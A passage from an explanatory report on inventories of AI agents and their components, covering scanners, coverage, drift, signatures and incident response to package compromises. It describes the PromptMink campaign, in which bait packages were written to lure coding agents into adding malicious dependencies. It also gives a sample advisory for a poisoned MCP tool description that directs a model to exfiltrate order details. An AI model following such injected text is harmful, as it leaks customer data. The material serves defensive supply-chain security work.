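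An access restriction protected Okta, and a list of integrations would not have stopped the attacker. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) calls the restriction the most important control in Okta's defence, but notes that many online services don't offer one. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting it up also takes a lot of manual work. An inventory could help a company decide where that work is worthwhile, starting with the tokens that give access to the most data.

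Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that late that October, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another business service that connects to Salesforce. A company that had prepared a record only for Drift would have had to prepare a new one for Gainsight.

### Whether permissions belong in the inventory

Dutta and Moharir argue that an agent can become more dangerous while its software and model stay the same, which they call *authority drift*. If the shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £500, a single bad decision could cost ten times as much. A buyer who compared last month's SBOM with today's wouldn't see this change, because every package version and model name would be the same.

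The G7 group left autonomy out because countries may deal with it differently, which is not a technical objection. A shared field would need a shared scale, and seven governments might struggle to agree on one while their own rules are still changing. That is a reason to avoid a single autonomy rating, but not to leave out plain facts such as "can issue refunds up to £50 without approval".

SPDX 3.0 already has an optional autonomy field, as ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows, but it allows only "yes", "no" or no answer. An agent that refunds £5 and one that moves £5 million would both get a "yes", so the field is too coarse for the shop's purposes.

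Opponents can reply that companies already have access-management systems to record permissions. Those systems control what a token can do, so a copy of their settings in an inventory could be wrong without anyone noticing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says, however, that access management covers who logs in but gives little insight into how online services use and manage tokens among themselves. The stolen Drift tokens connected one service to another in this way. The shop can reduce the risk of conflicting records by having a program copy permissions from each service every night.

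Permissions may also change too quickly for an inventory to track. Cloudflare has replaced the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week since the Drift theft. An inventory entry doesn't have to change with each new secret, though, if it records only the token's name, what it gives access to and who can revoke it. Agents that exist for a single task are harder to cover because they may be gone before the nightly copy. The shop could record the maximum permissions any temporary agent may receive and leave the details to its logs.

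The size of the record is a smaller problem. AgentFlow's median graph had 208 nodes and 206 links, which a program can search almost instantly. The largest had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 links, too many to review by eye, and putting them in an ordinary SBOM would make the package list harder to use.

The best reason for a separate file is that the supplier of a component doesn't know what each customer allows it to do. Larkmail's developer can state that the email server needs permission to send messages, but only the shop knows that it also gave the server permission to read the mailbox. If the developer listed the permissions its product needs and the shop recorded those it granted, a program could compare the two and flag the extra one. The shop could also give its own customers the package list without revealing which key opens the payment service, information that would be valuable to an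 attacker.

Dutta and Moharir likewise suggest keeping AgentRiskBOM as a separate profile that refers to existing inventories, and CycloneDX 2.0's planned section for declared behaviour could hold similar facts. With either format, the shop should take each limit from the system that enforces it. Its record might correctly list the refund program's limit as £50 while the payments key allows refunds of any size. Anyone who stole the key could then bypass the program and its limit.

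## Producing an inventory and checking that it is accurate

The shop's staff could manually fill in every entry described so far, because the shop has one agent and they know about it. A large company may have hundreds of agents, including many that employees set up without telling anyone, so it needs a systematic way to find them.

| Method | What it reads | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
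| Scanning source and settings files | Code, dependency lists, prompt files, MCP settings | Parts an agent could use | Text stored elsewhere, and anything the program decides while running |
| Scanning employees' computers | Running programs, connections, installed software, settings | Agents on each machine | Agents that finish between scans, and agents in the cloud |
| Observing agents through a gateway or logs | Requests to models and tools | Models, prompts and tools in use | Agents that bypass the gateway, and parts that stay idle |
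| Requiring registration before use | What the owner declares | Owner, purpose and approved parts | Unregistered agents and later changes |

### Scanning files

A static scanner examines files without running them. One small open-source example, *AgentBOM*, searches a project for model names, six well-known agent frameworks, MCP settings and prompt files such as AGENTS.md. It also flags risky abilities the agent seems to have, such as running commands. It doesn't start MCP servers or use the network either, so a reviewer can safely scan a suspicious project with it.

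This caution limits what the scanner can find. In the shop's project, it could find the email server in a settings file but not the server's tool descriptions. It would miss a system prompt kept in a database, and it wouldn't recognise tillflow as an agent framework. It also skips files over one megabyte.

Another scanner with almost the same name, *agent-bom*, scans more, including skills, container images, cloud accounts and the settings of over 20 agent programs. Its documentation warns that "incomplete evidence is not a clean result". The two scanners come from different developers, and neither is OWASP's AgBOM, so an inventory should give the full package name and version of the tool that produced it.

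A scanner can also fail on a whole programming language. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis caught both of the deliberately flawed servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript. Running the servers in a sandbox caught all seven.

Running a server also gives more complete descriptions of its tools than reading its source code. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) found 588 tools in 36 repositories by reading source code, but found descriptions for only 377 of them. It found 539 tools by running servers from 35 repositories, and all of them had descriptions. Many other servers did not start automatically, often because of dependency or packaging problems, so a company would need both methods.

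### Scanning computers

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe Agent Detector, a program that checks Windows computers every hour. It looks for programs connected to known AI services, checks whether they also run commands, and reads settings and lists of installed software. When it finds an agent, it notifies the employee but does not block anything.

Behaviour alone is a poor way to identify agents, because an ordinary package installer also keeps a connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis built three programs that behaved exactly like agents but connected to services without AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged all three as agents, but Agent Detector flagged none because it also checks which service a program is using.

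They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, five times each, on one computer. It found ten every time and the other two in three runs out of five. In separate tests it missed an agent that ran for five seconds, an agent inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, and an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

Many real agents work in short bursts. When one agent called its model every ten seconds and then closed the connection, 40 scans at random times found it 15 times. At that rate, if each scan is independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 2% chance (0.625⁸) of missing an agent that worked all day. An agent that worked for one hour would be scanned once, with a 62.5% chance of being missed.

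Even these figures are favourable, because the agent used Anthropic, which has its own range of network addresses. Many providers share addresses with unrelated companies. For those providers, Agent Detector would usually have to detect the agent running a command during the same scan, which happened in only four of the 40.

Scans can also list software that isn't installed. On the test computer, three uninstalled tools had left folders behind. An earlier version of Agent Detector reported traces of a GitHub program that wasn't installed, because a different GitHub product had started using the same folder.

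### Gateways and registration

A gateway is a service through which a company routes its agents' requests to models. It can record the model name, system prompt and tool descriptions in each request, including text that a file scanner would miss. But Canale and Soulis point out that in most agents, a user can change one setting to send requests elsewhere. A model on the user's own computer also creates no outside traffic. The company can partly prevent users from bypassing the gateway by giving only the gateway its keys for accessing models, but an employee could still use a personal account.

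A gateway also lists only what agents use while it is watching. An agent that prepares the annual accounts might not appear until spring.

With registration, the company records an agent before it starts work. AgentHub, a prototype registry from Pautsch and colleagues, checks each agent's manifest at publication, ties supporting evidence to one version, and keeps a log that people can add to but not rewrite. An entry can be active, deprecated or revoked, and searches take this status into account by default. A company could adopt the same idea and refuse to issue credentials to unregistered agents.

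Registration supplies facts that scanners can't discover, such as who is responsible for an agent and what it is for. But it depends on owners declaring those facts correctly and reporting changes. The first experiments with AgentHub tested how well it matched people's requests to suitable agents, so they don't show whether entries stay accurate.

### How accurate the generators are

Even for ordinary software, popular inventory generators produce very different lists. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects and compared their lists with each project's lockfile.

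| Generator | Packages found in JavaScript projects | Packages found in Rust projects |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

The JavaScript scores are low mostly because Syft and Trivy often leave out packages that programmers use only during development. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. That list would be fine for checking the finished program but badly incomplete for checking whether malware had run on a programmer's laptop.

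Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories. This is dangerous because an empty inventory can still be a valid file, and searching it for a flawed package would return no match. None of the three generators filled in the supplier field, although the publisher's name would have been the best early clue to the Postmark impostor.

Python projects have a similar problem. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Syft and Trivy, when given a common type of dependency list, included only direct dependencies with an exact version. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reported that 74.4% of the dependencies it found had no explicit version. If the shop's project is similar, its inventory could omit most of the dependencies its programmers chose.

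Generators also miss software that people install by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. About half of the images contained manually installed packages, and well-known generators missed 30% to 70% of those packages. The paper also cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application.

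Inventories of models are often hard to complete because nobody has published the facts. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 models. Their completeness scores averaged 54.31 out of 100. Every AIBOM included basic identification, but on average they had only 19.51% of the model-card information. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions had any real content, and no AIBOM recorded the model's autonomy. The score measures only whether a field has an entry, so a false licence would raise it as much as a true one.

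*AIGen*'s developers checked the contents of 124 generated fields and rated 91% of them perfect or good, but the fields came from eight machine-learning projects and no agents.

The best comparison of tools for finding agents is Wang and colleagues' test on 100 open-source projects. AgentFlow found 784 agents, Drako's generator 141, Cisco's 17 and Trusera's none. The choice of tool therefore matters a great deal, but the counts don't show how many agents each tool missed. The researchers checked AgentFlow's inventories by hand but did not report recall, the share of real agents it found. Canale and Soulis measured detection, but only on agents they had built themselves. None of these studies measured recall on the agents that a company runs, so a vendor who promises a complete agent inventory has no published test to support the claim.

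Other tests cover whether scanners recognise malicious components, which is a separate skill from listing them. The results are poor:

- Invariant Labs' scanner flagged four of 120 malicious MCP servers in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). The set included attacks in start-up code, which a scanner of tool descriptions is not designed to catch.
- In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's MCP scanner, running offline without a language model, flagged 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of harmless ones. Random guessing would do about as well.
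- Five scanners that examined the same 27,111 skills rarely agreed on which were malicious, according to *Context Matters* (2026).
- SkillFortify rejected all three target packages in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), but also all 20 legitimate ones. In Bhardwaj's own test it had raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills.

### What 80% coverage means

Suppose a company's inventory covers 80% of its agents, and researchers report a malicious package that five of the company's agents use. If omissions are independent, the chance that the inventory omits at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

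| Share of agents in the inventory | Chance of missing at least one of five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

An inventory that seems fairly complete can be a poor basis for announcing that every affected agent is safe. CISA wants readers to be able to rule out a flaw when the component containing it isn't listed, which requires coverage close to 100%.

Omissions are often related, however. If one team runs all five agents in a place the scanner can't reach, the scanner will miss all of them. When omissions are fully linked, the chance of missing at least one agent falls to 20%, but a company that misses one misses all five. Omissions can also be deliberate. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes attacks that manipulate the list by exploiting how generators read dependency files.

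The company can't calculate its coverage directly, because it doesn't know how many agents it has. It can estimate coverage by comparing two lists, the same method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the register contains 80 agents, and a scan of computers finds 50, of which 40 are in the register. This suggests that the register covers 80% of the company's agents and that the total is about 100. The coverage estimate will be too high if both methods tend to miss the same agents, such as a short script that an employee wrote and told nobody about.

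### Drift

*Drift* is the growing difference between an inventory and what is running. If a company takes inventory every Monday, a component added at a random time goes unlisted for three and a half days on average.

Agents make drift worse because they add components themselves. They install packages, start MCP servers and write scripts that run on a schedule. Some of those scripts call a model and become agents too. Canale and Soulis argue that the number of unapproved tools will grow exponentially if agents create them faster than the company retires them.

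Suppose a company has ten such tools, each leads to 0.3 new ones a month, and the company retires 10% a month. The total grows by 20% a month and reaches about 89 after a year. If the company retires 40% a month instead, about three remain after a year. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis did not measure the real rates, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

One way to detect drift is to watch what a program loads. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) does this for software written by coding agents, comparing the packages each agent declared with those its program used. The comparison can reveal undeclared packages and declared ones that the program never needs.

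In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) propose adding this kind of monitoring to the inventory itself. They report that their approach captured running dependencies better than existing tools did. Their "agents" are modules that follow set policies, and the tests used data-analysis software, so the results may not carry over to agents that use language models.

A company can also check each change before accepting it. *AgentBOM* can compare a project with an earlier scan and block a change that introduces a new MCP server or a risky ability. It does not block new ordinary packages, but the company could make programmers and coding agents download those through its own server, which would log each one as it arrives. The company can detect changes to tool descriptions by checking manifest hashes.

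### PromptMink

A campaign that began in September 2025 shows why packages chosen by agents need this attention. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, calls it PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

The attackers published two layers of packages. The first layer was bait, with useful functions for cryptocurrency software and no malicious code. Each bait package depended on many popular packages and a few malicious ones. The malicious packages formed the second layer and stole passwords and keys. The bait packages' documentation praised how well they worked. Pezo infers from this, and from the large number of packages, that the attackers were writing for coding agents that search for a package to fit a task. Attackers can test such documentation in advance by giving a coding agent a task and seeing which package it picks.

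On 28 February 2026, a change to a cryptocurrency trading agent added one of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk. The project's history lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change. The malicious package that the bait package depends on gave the attackers a way to reach users' wallets. In the only other use Pezo describes, a bot wrote on a social network for agents that it had created a cryptocurrency with the same package. These two cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to support ReversingLabs' statement that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people.

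An inventory of direct dependencies would have listed only the bait package, which contained nothing malicious. A complete inventory would have included the second-layer package, but its name kept changing. When npm removed @hash-validator/v2 on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code that day as @validate-sdk/v2 and pointed the bait to it. A company would have had to search for both names. Hashes of the individual code files would have helped, because the files were identical under both names.

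Over seven months, Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions. An inventory would be more useful if it also recorded whether a person or an agent chose each package, so that reviewers could check the agent's choices first.

### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature lets a user check that a particular person or system signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. An *attestation* is a signed statement of facts about a component, such as who built it and from what. The release of *AgentBOM* 0.6.0 on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, is an example.

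1. The developer marks version 0.6.0 in the GitHub repository vlcak27/agentbom. This starts a workflow, a list of automatic steps, called release.yml.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a token that proves which repository and workflow it is.
3. The workflow computes the package's hash and writes a statement in a format called in-toto. The statement has a subject, which is the file's name and hash, and a claim about that file. Here the claim is that this workflow published it.
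4. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate for a new key. The certificate expires within minutes. The workflow signs the statement and discards the key, so there is no permanent key for a thief to steal.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, which makes it hard for anyone to sign something secretly or change the record later.
6. PyPI verifies the attestation and displays it beside the package.

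A user's software can then compute the hash of the downloaded file, compare it with the one in the statement, and check the signature and the log. It also has to check that the certificate names the repository the user expected, because an attacker's file can carry a valid signature too.

Sigstore and in-toto are general tools. Two specifications apply them to particular problems: SLSA, which sets rules for building software securely, and the model-signing format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security.

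| Tool | What the signer signs | Who signs | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Any file or statement | A person or workflow that can prove its identity | Which account signed it, and that it has not changed |
| in-toto | A claim about a file with a particular hash | Whoever makes the claim | What that signer asserts about this exact file |
| SLSA provenance | A record of how a system built the file, and from which source | The build system | Where the source code came from and what built it |
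| OpenSSF model signing | A list of hashes covering the model's files | Usually the model's publisher | That the downloaded files match what the signer had |

The attestation for version 0.6.0 identifies the workflow that uploaded the file, but it doesn't establish where the file was built, because a workflow can upload a file that someone made elsewhere. SLSA provenance covers the build itself. SLSA also has a format for signing the results of checks, and Pautsch and colleagues suggest adapting it for agents. The shop's auditor could use a similar format to sign a statement that a system prompt with a particular hash had passed review.

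If the shop downloaded heron-8b, model signing would let it check the tokenizer, template and weights together, but signing would not help with a hosted model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes and details of the datasets, so nobody has to reconstruct those facts later from an incomplete model card.

A valid signature proves where a file came from and that it is intact, but it doesn't show the signer's intentions. The PromptMink attackers controlled their own packages, so they could have signed each one correctly, and a check would have confirmed that the malware came from them. In the Cursor marketplace case, by contrast, a check for Anthropic's signature would have caught the altered extension. PyPI confirms the publisher on its page for *agent-bom*, but also warns there that it "cannot guarantee the quality, security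 or suitability of any given package".

CISA wants whoever compiles an inventory to sign it, but doesn't treat the signature as proof that the inventory is accurate or complete. A supplier can validly sign a list that omits a fifth of its agents. A customer can look for such gaps by running its own inventory generator on the delivered software and asking the supplier to explain every difference between the two lists.

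## Whether inventories help incident response

When someone reports a malicious or flawed component, a company has to find out whether it is affected, stop the damage and tell the people concerned. An inventory helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

| Step | What the team has to find out | What an inventory contributes | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something wrong? | Little, unless a hash changes unexpectedly | Scanners, monitoring, outside researchers |
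| Find what is affected | Which systems have the bad component, or had it? | Names, versions, hashes and dates | Installation logs |
| Contain | What has to stop running? | Locations, owners and links to other components | Someone with the authority to stop an agent |
| Revoke credentials | Which passwords and tokens could the attacker have? | Their names, and who can cancel them | Access to the services that issued them |
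| Reconstruct | What did the attacker do? | The period when the component was installed | Logs from agents, networks and outside services |
| Notify | Who needs to know? | The products that contained the component | Records of whose data the attacker could reach |

An inventory is most clearly useful for finding affected systems, because the team already knows which name and version to look for. Using one to detect an attack that nobody has reported is much harder. *agent-framework compromised*, from the security company Endor Labs, describes two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents. Endor Labs says it spotted them within three minutes of publication, but a customer's inventory would have listed them as routine updates.

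The team should stop the malicious program before replacing the credentials it stole, because a program that is still running can steal the new ones too. The team should then replace the credentials from a clean machine. Having the agent owner's name in the inventory saves time at this stage, because somebody has to decide whether to switch off an agent that customers are using.

Suppliers also have customers to notify. In June 2026, after attackers added a credential stealer to 73 of Microsoft's open-source projects, the company contacted a small number of customers who might have downloaded the altered code, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft restores some GitHub repos* (2026). A supplier needs its own download records to identify such customers, because it can't see their inventories.

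### Evidence on response time

CISA argues that organisations can use SBOM data to drive "machine-speed actions" against security risks, but it cites no measured response times. Endor Labs, a vendor, reports that it noticed a bad package in three minutes, but this figure doesn't show how quickly any customer removed the package.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, reviewed the response to Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software library, in a July 2022 report. One federal department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for 16 people. The organisations that responded best already knew where they used the library and had staff and procedures ready, but few organisations could do this. The Board thought software bills of materials (SBOMs) had promise but were not yet good enough. Their fields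 were inconsistent, they often lacked version numbers, and recipients had trouble processing them automatically.

This is indirect evidence for keeping an inventory. Organisations that know what they run probably also have more security staff, so the inventory is not the only reason they respond faster. The 33,000 hours cover the whole response, including upgrades the department would have needed even with a perfect inventory.

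Later evidence is mostly about the quality and use of inventories. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 50 open-source SBOMs in which two-fifths lacked version information and none met the Commerce Department's minimum. Without a version, matching a component to a known vulnerability shows only that a system might be affected. A companion paper by Radanliev and colleagues relays an estimate that 27,000 organisations use Dependency-Track, a free program that checks SBOMs against vulnerability databases. The program's creator derived this number from 202 million requests in a month, at about 250 per organisation per day. The estimate suggests that many organisations find SBOMs worth checking, but it doesn't show how much time SBOMs save.

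An inventory can add work. Both papers repeat an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. If a search returns 100 matches and each takes two hours to check, the team spends 190 of those 200 hours on matches that turn out to be harmless. The estimate applies to accidental flaws, so if a search finds a package built to steal passwords, the team should treat nearly every match as serious.

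A convincing test would give two similar teams the same advisory, but only one an inventory, and compare how long each team took and how many affected systems each missed. Neither CISA's argument nor the Board's report includes such a test, so the best evidence for agents comes from individual incidents.

### The Microsoft Agent Framework compromise

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source package that does roughly the job tillflow does for the shop. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions on PyPI under its usual name, agent-framework. Most of the times below come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz.

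| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes the genuine version 1.26.0 |
| 17 November, 20:35 | The attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
| By 21:13 | 1.26.1 is gone, and 1.26.2 is the newest version |
| About 21:20 | 1.26.2 is gone too |
| 22:03 | Wiz publishes Read's report |

The 21:13 entry is from Endor Labs, and the 21:20 estimate is from Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Read confirms only that both versions had disappeared by 21:30. The exposure window therefore lasted about 45 minutes and closed before most companies could have heard of the attack.

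Microsoft (2026) confirmed on 25 November that both uploads were unauthorised and contained code that steals credentials. Only this Python package was affected, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), and Microsoft advised affected companies to rebuild their environments and renew their credentials. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed, even if no program used the package. A company therefore couldn't rule out a compromise by showing that its agent had never called the framework.

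Suppose a company has a laptop, a server and a *build machine*, which is a temporary computer that downloads packages, tests a program and is then deleted. An inventory program scans every machine at 2 a.m.

| | Laptop | Build machine | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November, 20:50 | Installs 1.26.1 | Starts up and installs 1.26.1 | Keeps its pinned 1.26.0 |
| 20:58 | Still has 1.26.1 | Finishes its tests, and the cloud provider deletes it | Still has 1.26.0 |
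| 18 November, 02:00, inventory scan | 1.26.1 | No entry | 1.26.0 |
| Could the attacker have its credentials? | Yes | Yes | No |

The scan finds the laptop but misses the build machine, which may have held more valuable credentials, such as a key for releasing new software. Another build machine started the next morning would install 1.26.0 and look clean. Checking the public registry would not help either. Five days later, PyPI's release history no longer showed the two bad versions, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

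A company that starts 200 build machines a day, spread evenly, would have started about six during those 45 minutes. To find them afterwards, the company needs a record of what each build machine installed, when, and which credentials it could read. These records have to be stored elsewhere, since anything saved only on a build machine disappears with it. Microsoft (2026) had given a similar warning in April, after attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package. Build machines could have been exposed just by selecting a bad version during installation.

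Dated records also need to include version numbers. Read warns that a search for the first malicious version's files would miss the second, which used different file names. A search for both version numbers would find both. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that the usual command for uninstalling the package starts Python and so runs the malicious code again. Rebuilding the machine avoids this.

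An inventory that recorded provenance might have given an early warning. Read found no release numbered 1.26.1 in Microsoft's source repository, and the upload lacked the source package that normally accompanies a release. A company could automatically hold back any new version without a matching release in its source repository, although some honest developers forget to create one. A rule to wait a day before installing new versions would also have worked.

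It is unclear how many companies lost credentials. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or around 180 in an average 45 minutes, and many of those would have been for older versions. Read reports that the service the attacker used to collect stolen data captured at most 50 requests, and one machine could send several. There were probably few victims, but a company with an affected build machine can't tell whether its credentials were in one of those requests, so it has to replace them.

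### LiteLLM and the search through build logs

In an earlier attack, on 24 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models, and several agent frameworks depend on it. An affected company then searched for where it was exposed.

Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company searched for malicious versions of LiteLLM, which its product Opik depends on. Staff checked the installation logs from more than 50 code repositories for the exact version each build had downloaded, and found that two automated build jobs had installed a malicious version. Employees also scanned every Python environment on their own machines and found no malicious copies.

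Comet therefore found all of its known exposure through the logs and none through the scan of current machines. Within hours, before it had finished investigating, it replaced the credentials those jobs could read. It says they were only test credentials. Comet has a reason to sound reassuring, since this is its own account of an incident that worried its customers. But it also admits two exposures that outsiders could not easily have discovered, which makes the account more believable.

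Comet found that its projects with a lockfile had stayed on a safe version of LiteLLM. Some of its other projects accepted any version from 1.79.2 upward, so they could have installed a malicious one that day. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* also cites a lockfile as the reason its customers were not affected.

The published times for the attack differ considerably.

| Source | Period on 24 March (UTC) |
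|---|---|
| LiteLLM, when PyPI offered the malicious versions | 10:39 to about 11:19 |
| LiteLLM, when an installation might be affected | 10:39 to 16:00 |
| Comet, exposure window | About 09:00 to 13:30 |
| Search script on LiteLLM's page | 08:00 to 12:44 |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives three of these periods. PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions had been deleted by 16:00. Comet's window starts before LiteLLM says those versions existed. A company that searched only the 40 minutes could miss a later installation from its own cache of downloaded packages. It should search by version number first and use the times only when a log doesn't record the version.

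The search script, which a volunteer wrote to look for the two versions in a company's build logs, has a more serious weakness. If a log is missing or the script isn't allowed to read it, the script treats that build as if it had searched the log and found nothing. A company whose logs had expired could therefore get the message "No matches found" when the script had checked no builds. A better script would list the builds it couldn't check separately.

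Some companies answered quickly. Dropzone AI told customers in *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), about 11 hours after the first upload, that the package was not in its systems. A fast denial shows that a company could reach a conclusion that day, but confirming that conclusion would take a later audit.

Logs also helped outsiders test an explanation of the attack. LiteLLM believed the attacker had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its build process used. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of the project's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every build in the sample had installed a clean version of Trivy. This makes the most obvious route through Trivy less likely, but it doesn't rule out every route.

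The total damage is uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. Comet's figure of 95 million downloads a month works out to about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. The 434,000 may therefore include pipelines that could have installed a malicious version but didn't.

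Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. This time the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, so a signature check would have passed, according to LiteLLM (2026). The malicious version also reached the registries for the official Docker images, whose users had been safe in March, so a team that reused its March checklist could have missed affected systems. LiteLLM also found that some of its early statements were wrong and published a corrected account two days later. A company should therefore save its search and run it again whenever the supplier changes the advisory.

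### Statements that a product is not affected

After incidents like these, customers ask every supplier whether its product is affected. Suppliers can answer in two machine-readable formats. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) covers whole advisories, including the affected products and the remedy. Version 2.0 is an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153:2025. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which dates from 2021, gives the status of one product for one vulnerability as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Suppliers can publish VEX statements as CSAF files.

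In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM responded with a notice in ordinary prose. The same facts would fit into a VEX statement like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | LiteLLM |
| Problem | Malicious code in mistralai 2.4.6 |
| Status | Not affected |
| Reason | LiteLLM does not install or use mistralai |

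A customer with 500 programs could use software to combine this statement with its inventories, so nobody would have to read 500 notices. But the statement covers only the supplier's product. LiteLLM warned customers who had installed mistralai separately in the same environment to follow Mistral's advice. The customer still needs its own inventory to find those installations.

The reason in the last row also needs checking. LiteLLM pointed out that the malware in mistralai ran only when a program loaded the package, which LiteLLM never does. A supplier that gave the same reason for Microsoft Agent Framework would have been wrong, because in that case the malware ran even if no program loaded the package. Customers can't catch this kind of mistake if VEX statements give only a status.

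Suppliers also have an interest in answering "not affected", and signing the statement doesn't make their investigation any more reliable.

### Experiments with automated advisories

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues tried to produce VEX statements automatically from evidence of what an agent does when it runs. Their system starts with an SBOM and an AIBOM, records the agent's environment, and observes which components the agent uses and which security rules apply. It then assesses whether each known vulnerability is exploitable, writes a signed advisory in CSAF format, and repeats the process to check that the result is the same.

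An ordinary SBOM search compares only names and versions. It would report a flaw in an image-conversion library, for example, even if the agent never loads that library or a sandbox blocks the dangerous operation. In either case, the system could mark the agent as not affected.

The system was tested on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic agent workloads of 50 to 5,000 components, using vulnerability data from public databases.

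| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision: share of reported problems that were real | 0.96 |
| Recall: share of real problems that the system reported | 0.92 |
| F1 score | 0.93 |
| False alarms, compared with matching names and versions | Up to 42% fewer |
| AI-specific cases in which adding the AIBOM changed the answer | 31% |

Suppose a search returns 1,000 matches and 50 of them are exploitable. At these rates, the system would report 48 as exploitable, of which 46 would be, and miss the other four. That would save a great deal of checking, but if the system automatically told customers that those four flaws didn't affect them, the customers might stop looking. A team could use the results to decide what to check first, and have a person review each "not affected" statement about a dangerous flaw.

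The 31% figure suggests that information about models, prompts and tools can change the outcome, which is a reason to include them in an inventory. It doesn't show how often the new answer was better. Radanliev and colleagues present their results as evidence that the approach is feasible and more accurate than simple matching under controlled conditions, and caution against using the results as a measure of accuracy on real systems. They also didn't measure how long a human team took to respond.

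This approach is harder to apply to agents, because a model may call a tool today that it hasn't used all month. If the system monitors an agent for a week and records no image conversions, it may wrongly report that the flawed library is out of reach. The permissions in the inventory would help, since they show which tools the agent could use, including those it hasn't used yet.

### Identifiers for prompts and tool descriptions

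Radanliev and colleagues note that VEX can't cover a vulnerability that has no identifier. For ordinary flaws, the identifier is usually a CVE number. Malicious packages can have their own identifiers, such as OSV's *MAL-2026-6083* (2026), which covers syncagents, a package that imitates a genuine one called agentsync.

Even packages don't always get the identifier that people search for. Safety, which sells vulnerability data, reports in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* that 12% of advisories never receive a CVE number, and that these are concentrated in AI software. Identifiers can also come late. The malicious releases in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-607* (2026) appeared on 8 June, but the record dates from 1 July. A company that relied on that record alone would have begun its search 23 days after the attack.

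Neither a CVE number nor a package version would identify a malicious sentence in a tool description on a remote server. An advisory could include a hash of the text for companies to compare with their saved manifests, but an attacker can defeat an exact hash by changing a comma or sending each customer a slightly different sentence. The advisory would therefore also need to describe the source and the dates. The following example, with invented details, shows what an advisory might contain for a courier's tracking server.

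| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | TEXT-2026-0417 |
| Kind of component | Tool description |
| Source | The server at mcp.parcelwren.example, tool "track_parcel" |
| Dates | 28 to 30 November 2026 |
| Hashes of known versions | Three |
| Effect | Directs the model to send order details to another address |
| What to check | Every agent that loaded this server's tools, even if it never called them |

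A company that had saved its manifests could compare the hashes and find exact copies within seconds. If it had saved only the server's address and the dates of use, it could still find every agent that might have read the text, but it would have more agents to investigate. For a skill like AIR's, the address of the linked page would take the place of the server's address.

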